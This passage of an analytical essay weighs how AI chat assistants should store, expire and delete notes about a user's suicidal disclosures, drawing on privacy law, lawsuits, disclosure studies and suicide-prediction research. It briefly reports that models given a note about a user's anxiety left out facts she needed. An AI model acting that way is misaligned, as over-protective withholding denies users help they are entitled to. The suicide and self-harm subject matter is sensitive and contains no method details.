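California's privacy law also treats inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's psychological trends or behavior. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences. The right to delete is narrower because it covers information that the business collected "from the consumer". That clearly includes Ines's own messages, but a company could argue that it excludes a conclusion its model drew from them, and the wording gives that argument some support.

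California also requires businesses to disclose how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they decide. This resembles the EU rule, except that a company could comply by giving one period for a broad category, without mentioning safety notes. A separate California law extends medical confidentiality to inferred mental health information in apps marketed as mental health services. Companies tend to avoid marketing general assistants that way.

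### Duties to notice

Lawmakers have begun requiring chatbot operators to look for information that privacy law discourages them from keeping. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many referrals they made, without any personal information about users.

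People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. It is debatable whether the law covers general assistants. It defines the systems it covers as those that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs across multiple interactions, and some people use ChatGPT this way. Bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service are exempt.

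The law, read narrowly, doesn't conflict with deletion. The operator has to recognize what Ines writes on Sunday and refer her to a crisis line. It can then delete her name and add one to an anonymous count. The text does not expressly require the operator to connect Sunday's message with Monday's question. A lawyer could argue that a protocol is inadequate if opening a new chat defeats it, but that is not an established rule.

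Negligence claims put more pressure on companies to remember. In their complaint against OpenAI, the Raines allege that its own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content and that the company did not intervene effectively. Keeping more records makes it easier to claim that a company knew of a risk, but a company that kept none could face the claim that it should have known, particularly after announcing a memory feature.

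American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold someone responsible for another person's suicide unless the two had a special relationship, such as a psychiatric hospital has with a patient or a jailer with a prisoner. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. A chatbot company might compare itself to those counselors. But a company that designs and sells a product has duties that a pastor does not, and someone who voluntarily takes on protecting another person can be liable for doing it carelessly. The lawsuits over chatbots may show whether courts accept the comparison to counselors.

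### What deletion means in practice

Suppose Ines deletes Sunday's chat and the note on Monday morning, and on Tuesday she asks for the maximum dose. If the company has erased everything, the model answers without any record of Sunday's conversation. If she then dies, her family may ask why the company erased what it knew. If the company kept a hidden copy and used it to refuse her request, she might be safer, but the company might have broken the law on erasure.

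Deletion also takes time, normally up to 30 days for a ChatGPT conversation, and a court can suspend it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles.

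The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and many of the developers who build on OpenAI's models, but not users of the Enterprise and Edu versions. A district judge upheld it that June. Because of a dispute over newspaper articles, OpenAI therefore had to keep chats in which people with no part in the case had discussed their marriages or their health.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an order the court approved that October, and the company returned to its normal deletion schedule. The order didn't release the logs already set aside, so a user who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 can't assume that it disappeared within 30 days. The order also allowed further preservation for accounts the newspapers identified. In January 2026, the district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified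 chats as evidence.

The GDPR allows companies to keep data that they need for legal claims. It is debatable whether that covers the chats of Europeans who are not involved in an American copyright case, and Article 48 limits the effect of foreign court orders that demand personal data. A court can order a company to preserve a safety note only if the note still exists when the order arrives, so a note that expires in days exposes its subject less than one that lasts for years.

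### A note that could meet both duties

A narrow note would record one dated fact for one purpose and expire unless the user gave a new sign of danger.

| Feature | How it helps the company notice | How it helps the user be forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Choice offered on a calm day | Keeps the protection ready before a crisis | Provides the clearest Article 9 ground |
| Dated record of what the user wrote | Lets the model judge a later request in context | Avoids a lasting diagnosis |
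| Separate storage, used only for dangerous requests | Puts the warning where it matters | Keeps it out of cover letters and advertising |
| Published expiry date | Covers the period just after the disclosure | Limits storage without a request |
| Notice the next day, with a way to object | Prompts corrections that make the note more accurate | Makes the other rights usable |
| Anonymous count of referrals | Supplies the figures California requires | Survives deletion without identifying anyone |

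This design would fit the laws in the EU, Washington and California much better than an ordinary memory note. It would also give a company a reasonable answer to a negligence claim, because the company could point to a published period and the reason for it. A court might still find the period too short.

The legal question is hardest for users who refused or never made a choice. In the EU, a short expiry makes a note more proportionate but doesn't create an Article 9 exception. In Washington, the company would have to argue that the note was necessary to the service. Legislators could authorize a brief safety note without consent, and set its maximum length and the user's right to challenge it. Until they do, a company that keeps a note anyway is relying on an untested argument, while one that keeps none risks a court finding that it should have.

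## What remembered distress does to trust and disclosure

A safety note can protect a user only if she keeps telling the assistant how she is. When a reply about her cover letter shows that the assistant still has a record of that Sunday night, Ines may feel known, because she won't have to explain everything again. She may feel watched, because the assistant has kept what she wrote on the worst night of her year. Or she may fear that writing something similar again will have consequences, such as refusals or an alert to someone she knows. The same note can cause all of these reactions, but researchers have mostly studied them separately.

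### Feeling known

Early field evidence comes from CareCall, a voice chatbot that phones socially isolated people in South Korea for two or three minutes a week. Its users were mostly middle-aged or older people with low incomes. It ran without memory until September 2022, when its developers added summaries of what users said about their health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visited. If someone had mentioned leg pain, the chatbot could now ask how the leg was. Researchers compared 1,252 calls with 66 users whose chatbot had memory from the start and 81 whose chatbot never had it.

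Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, summarize the CareCall result as more familiarity and more sharing, but also more concern about privacy. The comparison probably overstates the benefits of memory. Users' groups depended on where they lived, not on random assignment. The CareCall study also excluded 27 people from the memory group because the chatbot had never mentioned anything it remembered about them. People who say little about their health give a chatbot little to remember, so excluding them would raise the memory group's average disclosure.

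Patients can also talk for longer without disclosing more, so longer calls don't necessarily show greater openness. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that on a clinical phone service, each additional reference to an earlier call was associated with an average of 2.47 more minutes of call time, while patients' satisfaction stayed the same. The references may not have caused the extra time, since longer calls leave more room for them.

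Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, studied 24 university students who talked to a voice agent for about five minutes in each of ten daily sessions. When students rated the agent's memory higher than they usually did, they tended to feel more comfortable with personal subjects in the next session. The study had no version of the agent without memory, so it can't show that memory caused the difference. The memory rating also included the statement that the agent "understands me", which is closer to feeling known than to memory. Students' ratings of the agent's memory dropped sharply in 24 of 202 session-to-session comparisons, even though the agent stored a new summary after every session.

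The strongest test so far is a randomized trial at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes Gemini. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In the memory group, the chatbot read a summary of the earlier conversations. In another group it read a profile based on a questionnaire, and in the control group it had neither. The memory group noticed that the replies were more personal. But compared with the control group, they did not feel closer to the chatbot or report deeper disclosures, and they regretted what they had shared about as much.

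The researchers also counted disclosures in the messages themselves. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The count also grew faster with memory, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests. People may tell a chatbot with memory slightly more without realizing it, or a chatbot that mentions yesterday's conversation may prompt more answers about it. The counts combine facts and opinions with feelings, so they don't show whether the extra disclosures were sensitive.

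Repeated use had a clearer effect than memory. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. People who use an assistant every night may therefore disclose more over time, whether or not it remembers them.

None of these studies was about people in crisis. *Remembering Is Not Enough* notes that research on AI and mental health still consists mostly of single sessions and short studies, and that in the few studies with a follow-up, earlier improvements had shrunk or disappeared. Five days is also too short to include a crisis, a recovery and a reply that brings the crisis up again.

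### Feeling watched

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, tested how people react when a chatbot refers to what they said in earlier sessions. Once a week for three weeks, 169 people chatted about flossing with a scripted chatbot, a type that language models have since largely replaced. The chatbot quoted what they had written the week before, paraphrased it, or referred to it only in general terms.

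Quoting and paraphrasing both made the chatbot seem more intelligent and engaging. Quoting also made people more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information, but there was no clear difference on the other five privacy questions. Concern was low in every group, and people's answers were no shorter.

An assistant that stores a user's exact words doesn't have to repeat them. It could use "I would rather not wake up tomorrow" to judge a question about a medicine, but refer only to "that difficult Sunday" if it has to mention the subject. Users could react much more strongly to having an old sentence about suicide repeated to them than one about sore gums.

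In a 2025 experiment, Cox and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot. One called itself a friendly stranger and said it would not remember the conversation. The other called itself a companion, said it would remember, and displayed the first day's chat on the second day. The 127 participants answered questions about loneliness on one day and about their hobbies on the other, in random order.

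People who discussed loneliness first were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 against 5.2 out of 7), and some found the companion's questions intrusive. People who discussed hobbies first were about equally comfortable with either version on the loneliness day, and they enjoyed the companion more (5.70 against 4.77). Answers about loneliness were longer with the stranger (86 words against 73), but that difference could have been chance.

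A promise to remember may therefore be most off-putting to someone who first opens an assistant because she is in distress. Ines had used hers for ordinary things, so she is more like the participants who began with hobbies. The stranger's promise to forget was also not quite true, since the researchers logged both groups' messages, though they did not read them. People were comfortable because they believed the chatbot would forget.

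Users are often wrong about how an assistant's memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought the memory ended with the chat window, and others thought the company added their conversations to the model's training data. Several said they didn't know how it worked. Users who think closing the chat erases everything may disclose more, then feel betrayed when the assistant brings it up later. Others may hold back even with memory off because they think their words train the model.

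Many of those interviewed already withheld some information. One filtered out important personal data before typing, and another wanted no memory at all. A third doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database. Another participant compared the model's ability to infer things about users to "running naked". Their suggestions for improving memory included timed deletion and a prompt asking them to approve changes. Most of their examples concerned bank details, identity numbers and unpublished research, so the interviews show more about general caution than about how people treat their own distress.

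These findings may explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Akbulut and colleagues changed what the chatbot remembered and did not tell people which version they had used until afterward, while the 2025 experiment changed what people were told. Being told about memory may affect disclosure more than memory itself does. If so, a company that announces a safety note could change what users write even if the note is almost never used.

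### Fear of consequences

Telling a clinician about suicidal thoughts can have consequences for a patient well beyond a note in the record. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a paper on safety planning, cites a study of psychotherapy clients, apparently by the psychologists Blanchard and Farber. Of the clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, 70% said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

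The 70% covers only clients who had hidden their thoughts, so it doesn't show how many clients hide them. People can also be wrong about how they would behave under different rules. But interviews with other groups suggest the same thing. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student in therapy at an out-of-state university held back because they didn't know the local reporting laws. In *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one woman told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her intent or plan.

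Partial disclosure would be hard for an assistant to recognize. A patient can attend every appointment, complete a safety plan and still hide how close she is to acting on suicidal thoughts. A user could likewise chat every night but leave out anything that would prompt the assistant to give a crisis line number.

Some patients fear being labelled. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care* reviews research in which young people named loss of privacy and words such as "risk" as reasons not to disclose. Others have been hurt by an earlier disclosure. A suicidal inpatient in *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations* said of people they had opened up to before, "they've used it against me".

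People hide mental health problems to protect other people's feelings as well as to avoid punishment. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analyzed TikTok videos on the subject and found that 34.4% presented disclosure as something that leads to punishment, mainly hospitalization. Nearly as many (31.1%) were about managing other people's feelings, for example by not upsetting a therapist or a parent. An assistant may make disclosure easier for people with this second motive, because there is nobody in the chat to upset. People who post such videos are unlikely to be typical of everyone who hides a mental health problem.

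The evidence from patients applies only partly to chat assistants. An assistant can't admit anyone to a hospital, and some people may confide in one for that reason. But that advantage shrinks as companies add consequences for disclosing distress, such as refusals in later chats or messages to relatives.

People may also fear losing control over the consequences of disclosure more than the consequences themselves. Local officials reviewed CareCall's recordings and contacted users who reported problems such as skipped meals or poor sleep. For someone who lives alone, a call from an official might be a reason to mention a problem. Clinicians interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* try to give clients some control by explaining beforehand when they would recommend hospitalization. They promise not to surprise clients and to discuss the decision with them.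 This seems sensible, but the clinicians' own account is weak evidence that their clients then disclosed more.

### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can alert someone the user has named. That is a serious consequence for a disclosure, but the user chooses it in advance. The contact has a week to accept the role. When OpenAI's automated systems detect a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user and suggests how they could start the conversation with the contact themselves.

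A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in.

Several of these features should reduce the fear of losing control, since the user picks the contact, gets a warning and knows that the contact won't see the chat. An hour may also be short enough to reach someone before an episode of intense suicidal thinking passes. But the warning comes just after the disclosure, when a user who regrets it can still write that she was joking. She may also learn which sentences trigger the warning and avoid them next time. OpenAI has not published the threshold for an alert or said whether removing the contact after the warning would stop the alert.

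OpenAI's announcement contains no data on whether people who enroll later disclose more or less. Comparing them with other users would be misleading, because people who enroll have someone they trust and are willing to involve. OpenAI could instead invite a random half of users to enroll and compare everyone it invited, whether or not they accepted, with everyone it didn't.

### The disclosure loop

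If telling an assistant about distress has a lasting effect on how it responds, users may disclose less, and the assistant would then have less information to use in protecting them. Longer-lasting protection could therefore leave some people less protected. This effect depends on four causal links, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Link | Evidence so far | Study that would test it |
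|---|---|---|
| A disclosure changes later replies | Good: companies describe it, and models given a mental health note answer differently | Ask deployed assistants the same questions with and without a stored disclosure |
| The user notices or expects the change | Moderate: interviews and complaints, but many users misunderstand memory | Ask users what they think the assistant has kept, then compare it with the record |
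| The user then says less | Consistent self-reports from patients; almost nothing on assistants in a crisis | Randomly assign what users are told about memory |
| Protective behavior has less to act on | Follows from how notes and classifiers work, but the size is unknown | Compare replies to dangerous requests with the earlier disclosure present and absent |

Even if every link in the loop holds, its harm may not outweigh the benefit of remembering. Suppose 500 users each disclose suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask about a dangerous dose in another. Without a note, the assistant responds carefully to the 40%, or 200 people, who mention their distress again. With a note, it responds carefully to 70%, or 350 people. The gain would disappear only if fewer than 286 of the 500 still disclosed, a fall of 43%.

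If the note raised the share only from 40% to 45%, an 11% fall in disclosure would cancel the gain. These numbers are invented, but a note that rarely works can do more harm than good even if it deters few people. In both cases, an even smaller fall would cancel the gain, because a user who stops disclosing also loses the help she would have received that night.

The third link matters most and is the hardest to test. A company could randomly assign users to different memory rules and tell each group truthfully which rules apply. For example, one group's safety notes could expire after a stated period, and another's could last until the user deletes them. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, as OpenAI estimated, detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate would take about 235,000 users in each group for a week. That is a small share of ChatGPT's users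 but far more than most university studies could recruit.

Fewer detected signs of distress could mean that people were hiding it, felt better, or had changed their wording in ways the classifier missed. The company would therefore also need to ask people, in an anonymous questionnaire kept separate from the chats, whether they had had suicidal thoughts they didn't mention to the assistant.

Researchers could also study the loop through psychiatric notes, which some patients can now read online. If clinics gave patients access on different dates, researchers could check whether they became more or less open afterward. The comparison with an assistant's memory page would be imperfect, because a patient upset by a sentence can ask the clinician what it meant.

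## Setting how long protection should last

Longer protection covers more of the months in which danger can return, but it also gives users more time to notice the special treatment and start saying less. A developer can use a short formula to weigh these effects when choosing an expiry date, although nobody yet knows the right numbers to put into it.

### A rule for ending one measure

The rule uses four quantities:

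- p0 is the probability that the user is in danger just after a signal, such as Ines's sentence about not waking up.
- H is the half-life, the time in which that probability halves.
- b is the benefit of a protective measure if the danger is real.
- c is the measure's cost, which every user bears whether or not she is in danger.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p0 is 0.2, H is 14 days, and withholding dangerous details does 100 times as much good for a user in danger as it does harm to any user. If the harm is 1, the expected benefit on the night of the signal is 0.2 × 100, or 20. The probability halves every two weeks, so the expected benefit is 10 on day 14, 5 on day 28, 2.5 on day 42 and 1.25 on day 56. Soon after that it falls below 1, and the measure can be expected to do more harm than good.

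The measure should therefore last for as many half-lives as it takes to bring 20 down to 1. That number is the base-2 logarithm of 20, about 4.3, which at 14 days each makes about 60 days. In general:

t = H × log2(p0 × b / c)

If p0 × b / c is less than 1, the measure isn't worth starting. The ratios in the table are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | b/c | Probability at which it stops paying | Duration |
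|---|---|---|---|
| Staying alert to new signs, without mentioning it | 1,000 | 0.1% | 107 days |
| Withholding dangerous details | 100 | 1% | 60 days |
| Unprompted check-ins | 20 | 5% | 28 days |
| Crisis line number under every reply | 6 | 17% | 4 days |
| Steering her toward a less demanding job | 2 | 50% | Never starts |

A single expiry date would therefore be wrong for most protective behavior. With these numbers, all but the last measure would be in force when Ines asked about the medicine on Monday. By week ten, the check-ins and the withholding would have ended and only the unspoken alertness to new signs would remain, so the assistant would return her cover letter without asking about her mood.

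Apart from the half-life, this is ordinary medical decision theory. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the standard version, in which a doctor treats a patient only if the probability of disease exceeds L / (L + P), where L is the loss from treating a healthy person and P is the profit from treating a sick one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* also notes that this threshold varies between clinicians and between patients. When everyone bears the cost, the threshold works out as c/b, which is 5% for the check-ins. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a 5% threshold means that leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. (The figure is 19 and not 20 because the sick person also bears the cost of treatment.)

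The loss from a refusal also varies between users. A nurse who asks about doses at work loses much more than someone who asks once a year. If she lost four times as much, withholding would last 32 days instead of 60.

### New signals and a raised floor

If Ines gives another sign on day 20, the remaining probability from the first one is about 0.07. The simplest response is to reset the probability to 0.2 and let it decay again from there, so that check-ins run until day 48 and withholding until about day 80. But a second sign within three weeks is probably more worrying than the first. If it raised the probability to 0.4, every measure would last one half-life longer, until day 62 for check-ins and about day 94 for withholding.

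A later, weaker sign should never shorten protection. She might write "I'm exhausted" on day 2, a message that would suggest a probability of only 0.05 if it came from a stranger. Software that replaced the earlier probability with this one would end the check-ins that day. The software should keep at least the higher of the two.

The formula also assumes that the probability eventually falls to almost nothing, which isn't true of many people who have been through a crisis. *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation* distinguishes a person's risk status, which compares them with other people and depends on lasting facts such as earlier attempts, from their risk state, which compares them with their own usual level. *Web-Based Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing for Adults With Suicidal Ideation*, the plan for a treatment trial, describes a related idea called fluid vulnerability theory,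 which holds that each person has a baseline risk as well as suicidal states that last a limited time. If the formula includes a baseline, the state still halves every H days, but the total levels off above zero.

| Floor | Withholding dangerous details | Unprompted check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 days | 28 days |
| 0.5% | 74 days | 30 days |
| 1% | Never lapses | 31 days |
| 5% | Never lapses | Never lapses |

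The floor hardly affects check-ins until it gets close to 5%. Withholding lasts ten weeks with a floor of 0.5% and forever with a floor of 1%, and nobody could measure a chat user's risk precisely enough to choose between them. So a developer who accepts the idea of a floor still needs to set a maximum duration on other grounds.

### What nobody knows

The half-life H affects duration more than p0 does, because doubling H doubles the duration of every measure, while doubling p0 adds only one half-life. The best available data suggest that 14 days is too short. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 2.1% of patients harmed themselves within four weeks of leaving a psychiatric hospital and 6.5% within a year. About a third of the year's cases therefore came in the first four weeks, whereas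 a 14-day half-life implies three-quarters. A half-life of about 50 days fits both figures. Withholding would then last seven months and check-ins 100 days.

Studies that question people on their phones instead suggest shorter protection, because intense episodes of suicidal thinking can pass within hours. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, found that they measured suicidal thoughts in very different ways, from a single yes-or-no question to long sets of items. Samples can also be small. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India*, which timed episodes by counting consecutive days with suicidal thoughts, could include only 14 of the 50 patients recruited.

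One kind of study measures how quickly an episode ends, and the other measures how quickly another episode becomes less likely. For an expiry date, H should describe the second. Even then, one number is too simple, because the suicide rate after a hospital stay falls fast at first and then much more slowly.

The value of p0 is just as uncertain. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* used health records to score patients' suicide risk after mental health visits. Of those in the top 5%, 5.4% attempted suicide within 90 days and 0.26% died. If p0 were 0.054, withholding would last 34 days and check-ins would last less than two days. "In danger" can reasonably mean something broader than a later attempt, but b would then be smaller, because it has to be the average benefit across that broader group.

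### Why prediction fails

Suicide prediction has a poor record even with full medical histories. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models ranked people by risk well, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

Newer methods have done little to change this. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of machine learning, covering 35 million records, and found that the algorithms predicted suicide and self-harm no better than the older questionnaires. In studies that followed patients over time, the algorithms rated as low risk more than half of those who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Some published results look better because the researchers tested the algorithm on a sample in which half the people were known cases,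 which makes a flag seem far more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

The main obstacle, as with crisis classifiers, is how rare the outcome is. Suppose a flag is ten times as common among people who go on to have the outcome as among those who don't, which is slightly better than the algorithms managed. Spittal and colleagues calculated how often that flag would be right over a year:

| Group and outcome | Share with the outcome | Share of flagged people with the outcome |
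|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

In *Self-harm* (2024), guidance first issued in 2022, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatment, tells staff not to use risk scales or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe. One reason for avoiding such categories, given in NICE's *Rationale and impact*, is that they imply that risk is static.

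NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* goes further and calls static risk sorting unacceptable. Four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been assessed as low or no risk at their last contact. That is a strong reason not to withdraw care from someone because of a low rating, but the ratings may still be informative. If staff had rated 97% of all patients as low or no risk, for example, the other 3% would have been about eight times as likely to die by suicide as those patients.

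The duration rule is open to the same objection because it uses an estimate of a user's risk to decide what she gets. It does treat risk as changing, since the estimate falls with time and rises with new signs. But a user whose estimated risk has fallen to 1% may be in as much danger as she was on the first night.

### Why cheap measures need less accuracy

The reply to the critics is that the accuracy a prediction needs depends on the response it triggers. In 2021, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, modeled two ways of helping American patients flagged by a computer. A safety plan with follow-up calls cost $96 per patient a year and cut suicide attempts by 17%. It was worth the money if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and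 cut attempts by 53%, and it was worth the money if at least 1.7% would. Both thresholds are low and, as in the duration rule, the cheaper measure has the lower one.

A forecast can meet this standard even if most of its flags are wrong. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a model built with the same type of neural network that underlies chat assistants. Of the 5% of patients it scored highest, about 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, so more than 98% of the flags were wrong. That rate is still eight times the 0.2% suicide death rate that Ross and colleagues required for therapy, though their patients came from primary care.

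Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) defend prediction on similar grounds in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, and argue that tools should report a probability instead of a category. Fazel has a stake in this argument because he helped develop one such tool, OxSATS. In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, the two also criticize the NICE guidance for drawing definitive conclusions from a review that included very little evidence.

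They write that a high rate of false alarms is acceptable if being flagged does no harm, a condition that a chat assistant may not meet. A health service can budget for the cost of a follow-up call, but a refusal or an unwanted check-in burdens the user. If it makes her hide the next crisis, c is much larger than it looks. Companies could measure this, but none has published a figure.

Low-burden measures also don't help people the classifier misses. Their period of extra protection never starts, so they get only the protection that everyone gets.

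### Long, short or the same for everyone

The best argument for long protection is that danger lasts for months. In a study that Spittal and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of the first year's self-harm came after the fourth week, so a note that expired after a month would miss most of it. The objections are that almost everyone with such a note is safe on any given day, and that a lasting note becomes a label. NHS England quotes someone who has felt suicidal: "We are people, not just a risk that must be managed."

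Defenders of long protection can reply that an assistant could stay alert for three months without ever mentioning that Sunday. This works only if the developer can limit the note's effect to dangerous requests. Models given a note about a user's anxiety have left out facts she needed, so a note meant only for dangerous requests may still affect the assistant's help with a cover letter.

One argument for short protection is that people change quickly. NHS England warns that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes, and a note from March may no longer describe the same person accurately in September. Clinicians sometimes account for this when they score risk. *Digitalized suicide risk assessment in emergency psychiatry services* describes a score that multiplies the weight of a major loss, such as a bereavement or separation, by 1.2 in the first week, 1.1 up to day 30 and 1.0 up to day 90. This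 declines much more slowly than a 14-day half-life, which removes about 95% of the probability by day 60.

Rapid change is also the main objection to short protection, because a crisis that fades in an evening can return the next week. Some users will then give a new sign that restarts the protection period, but with others the assistant may get that sign too late or not at all. NHS England notes that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, and that many who act on an impulse had no plan minutes earlier.

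The remaining position is to store nothing and protect everyone equally. Spittal and colleagues recommend something close to this for patients treated in hospital for self-harm. They say all of these patients should get an assessment of their needs, treatment for whatever can be changed, and follow-up care that has been shown to work, without being sorted by risk. This avoids labelling people, and no one misses out on care because an algorithm rated them low risk.

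Those patients have all harmed themselves, however, and 16% will do so again within a year. At that rate, a measure is worth giving to all of them if its benefit to each patient who would harm themselves again is more than about six times its burden on each patient. If only 0.15% of the people asking about a medicine were in danger, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for all its users, a measure for everyone would need a benefit to each person in danger about 670 times its burden on each person asking. Withholding the maximum dose from every parent with a feverish child would fall far short of that.

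Supporters could answer that an assistant can protect everyone equally without refusing everyone. It could give everyone the figure on the packet, with a warning about exceeding it and the number of a poison helpline. This would take almost no effort and would reach people whom no classifier detects. Ines would still get the figure on Monday, but that matters less if the packet is in her bathroom cabinet. Answering her would matter more if she asked something the leaflet doesn't cover, such as how much would be lethal, but an assistant should refuse that question from anyone.

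Giving everyone the same protection is therefore a good foundation, but it is a poor substitute for a note in the first days, when a request that is harmless from most people may be dangerous from her. After that, there is better evidence for quiet measures that last a few months than for visible ones that last more than a few weeks.

### Three ways to end protection

| Protection ends | If she is still in danger | If she has recovered |
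|---|---|---|
| On a set date | It lapses on schedule | She waits for the date |
| On evidence of recovery | It ends early if she hides how she feels | It may never end if she doesn't mention it |
| At her request | She can end it just when she needs it | It ends at once |

A date is the only one of these that needs nothing from the user. The company can publish it, and software can enforce it without a coordinator like those who review the VA's flags. But it takes no account of the person.

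Evidence of recovery reflects her own situation, but a chat provides little of it. Suppose that 1,000 users have each given a signal, 200 of them are in danger, and the assistant asks how they are. If 90% of those who are safe and 60% of those in danger say they are fine, 120 of the 840 people who say so are in danger. For someone who says she is fine, the probability of danger falls only from 20% to 14%, which shortens each measure by about a week. These percentages are invented too, but they fit NHS England's advice not to take a denial at face value. NHS England also advises against closed questions such as "Can you keep yourself safe?", which is roughly what an assistant asks when it is looking for a reason to stop being protective.

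When a user asks to end a measure, the developer learns instead that it burdens her more than the developer assumed. If that doubles c, the rule shortens the measure by 14 days. The developer should go further with check-ins and stop them as soon as she asks, because a check-in she resents is unlikely to do any good. Withholding dangerous details, however, can protect her even if she dislikes it.

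That measure could end a few days after the request instead of immediately. A delay of two or three days would outlast most intense episodes of suicidal thinking, while a user who simply disliked the note would be rid of it within the week. The delay would apply to the account, so starting a new chat would not avoid it.

A sensible default would combine these. Each measure would have its own published end date, which would be a guess at first. New signs would move that date later, and a statement that she feels better would move it slightly earlier. If she asked, the visible measures would end at once and the rest after a short delay.

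A company could improve its estimate of how long protection should last by following users who had shown a sign of risk and counting how many showed another in each later week. If the count halved every two weeks, 14 days would be about right. The count could also fall because people had stopped confiding in the assistant, so the company would have to check for that outside the chat.
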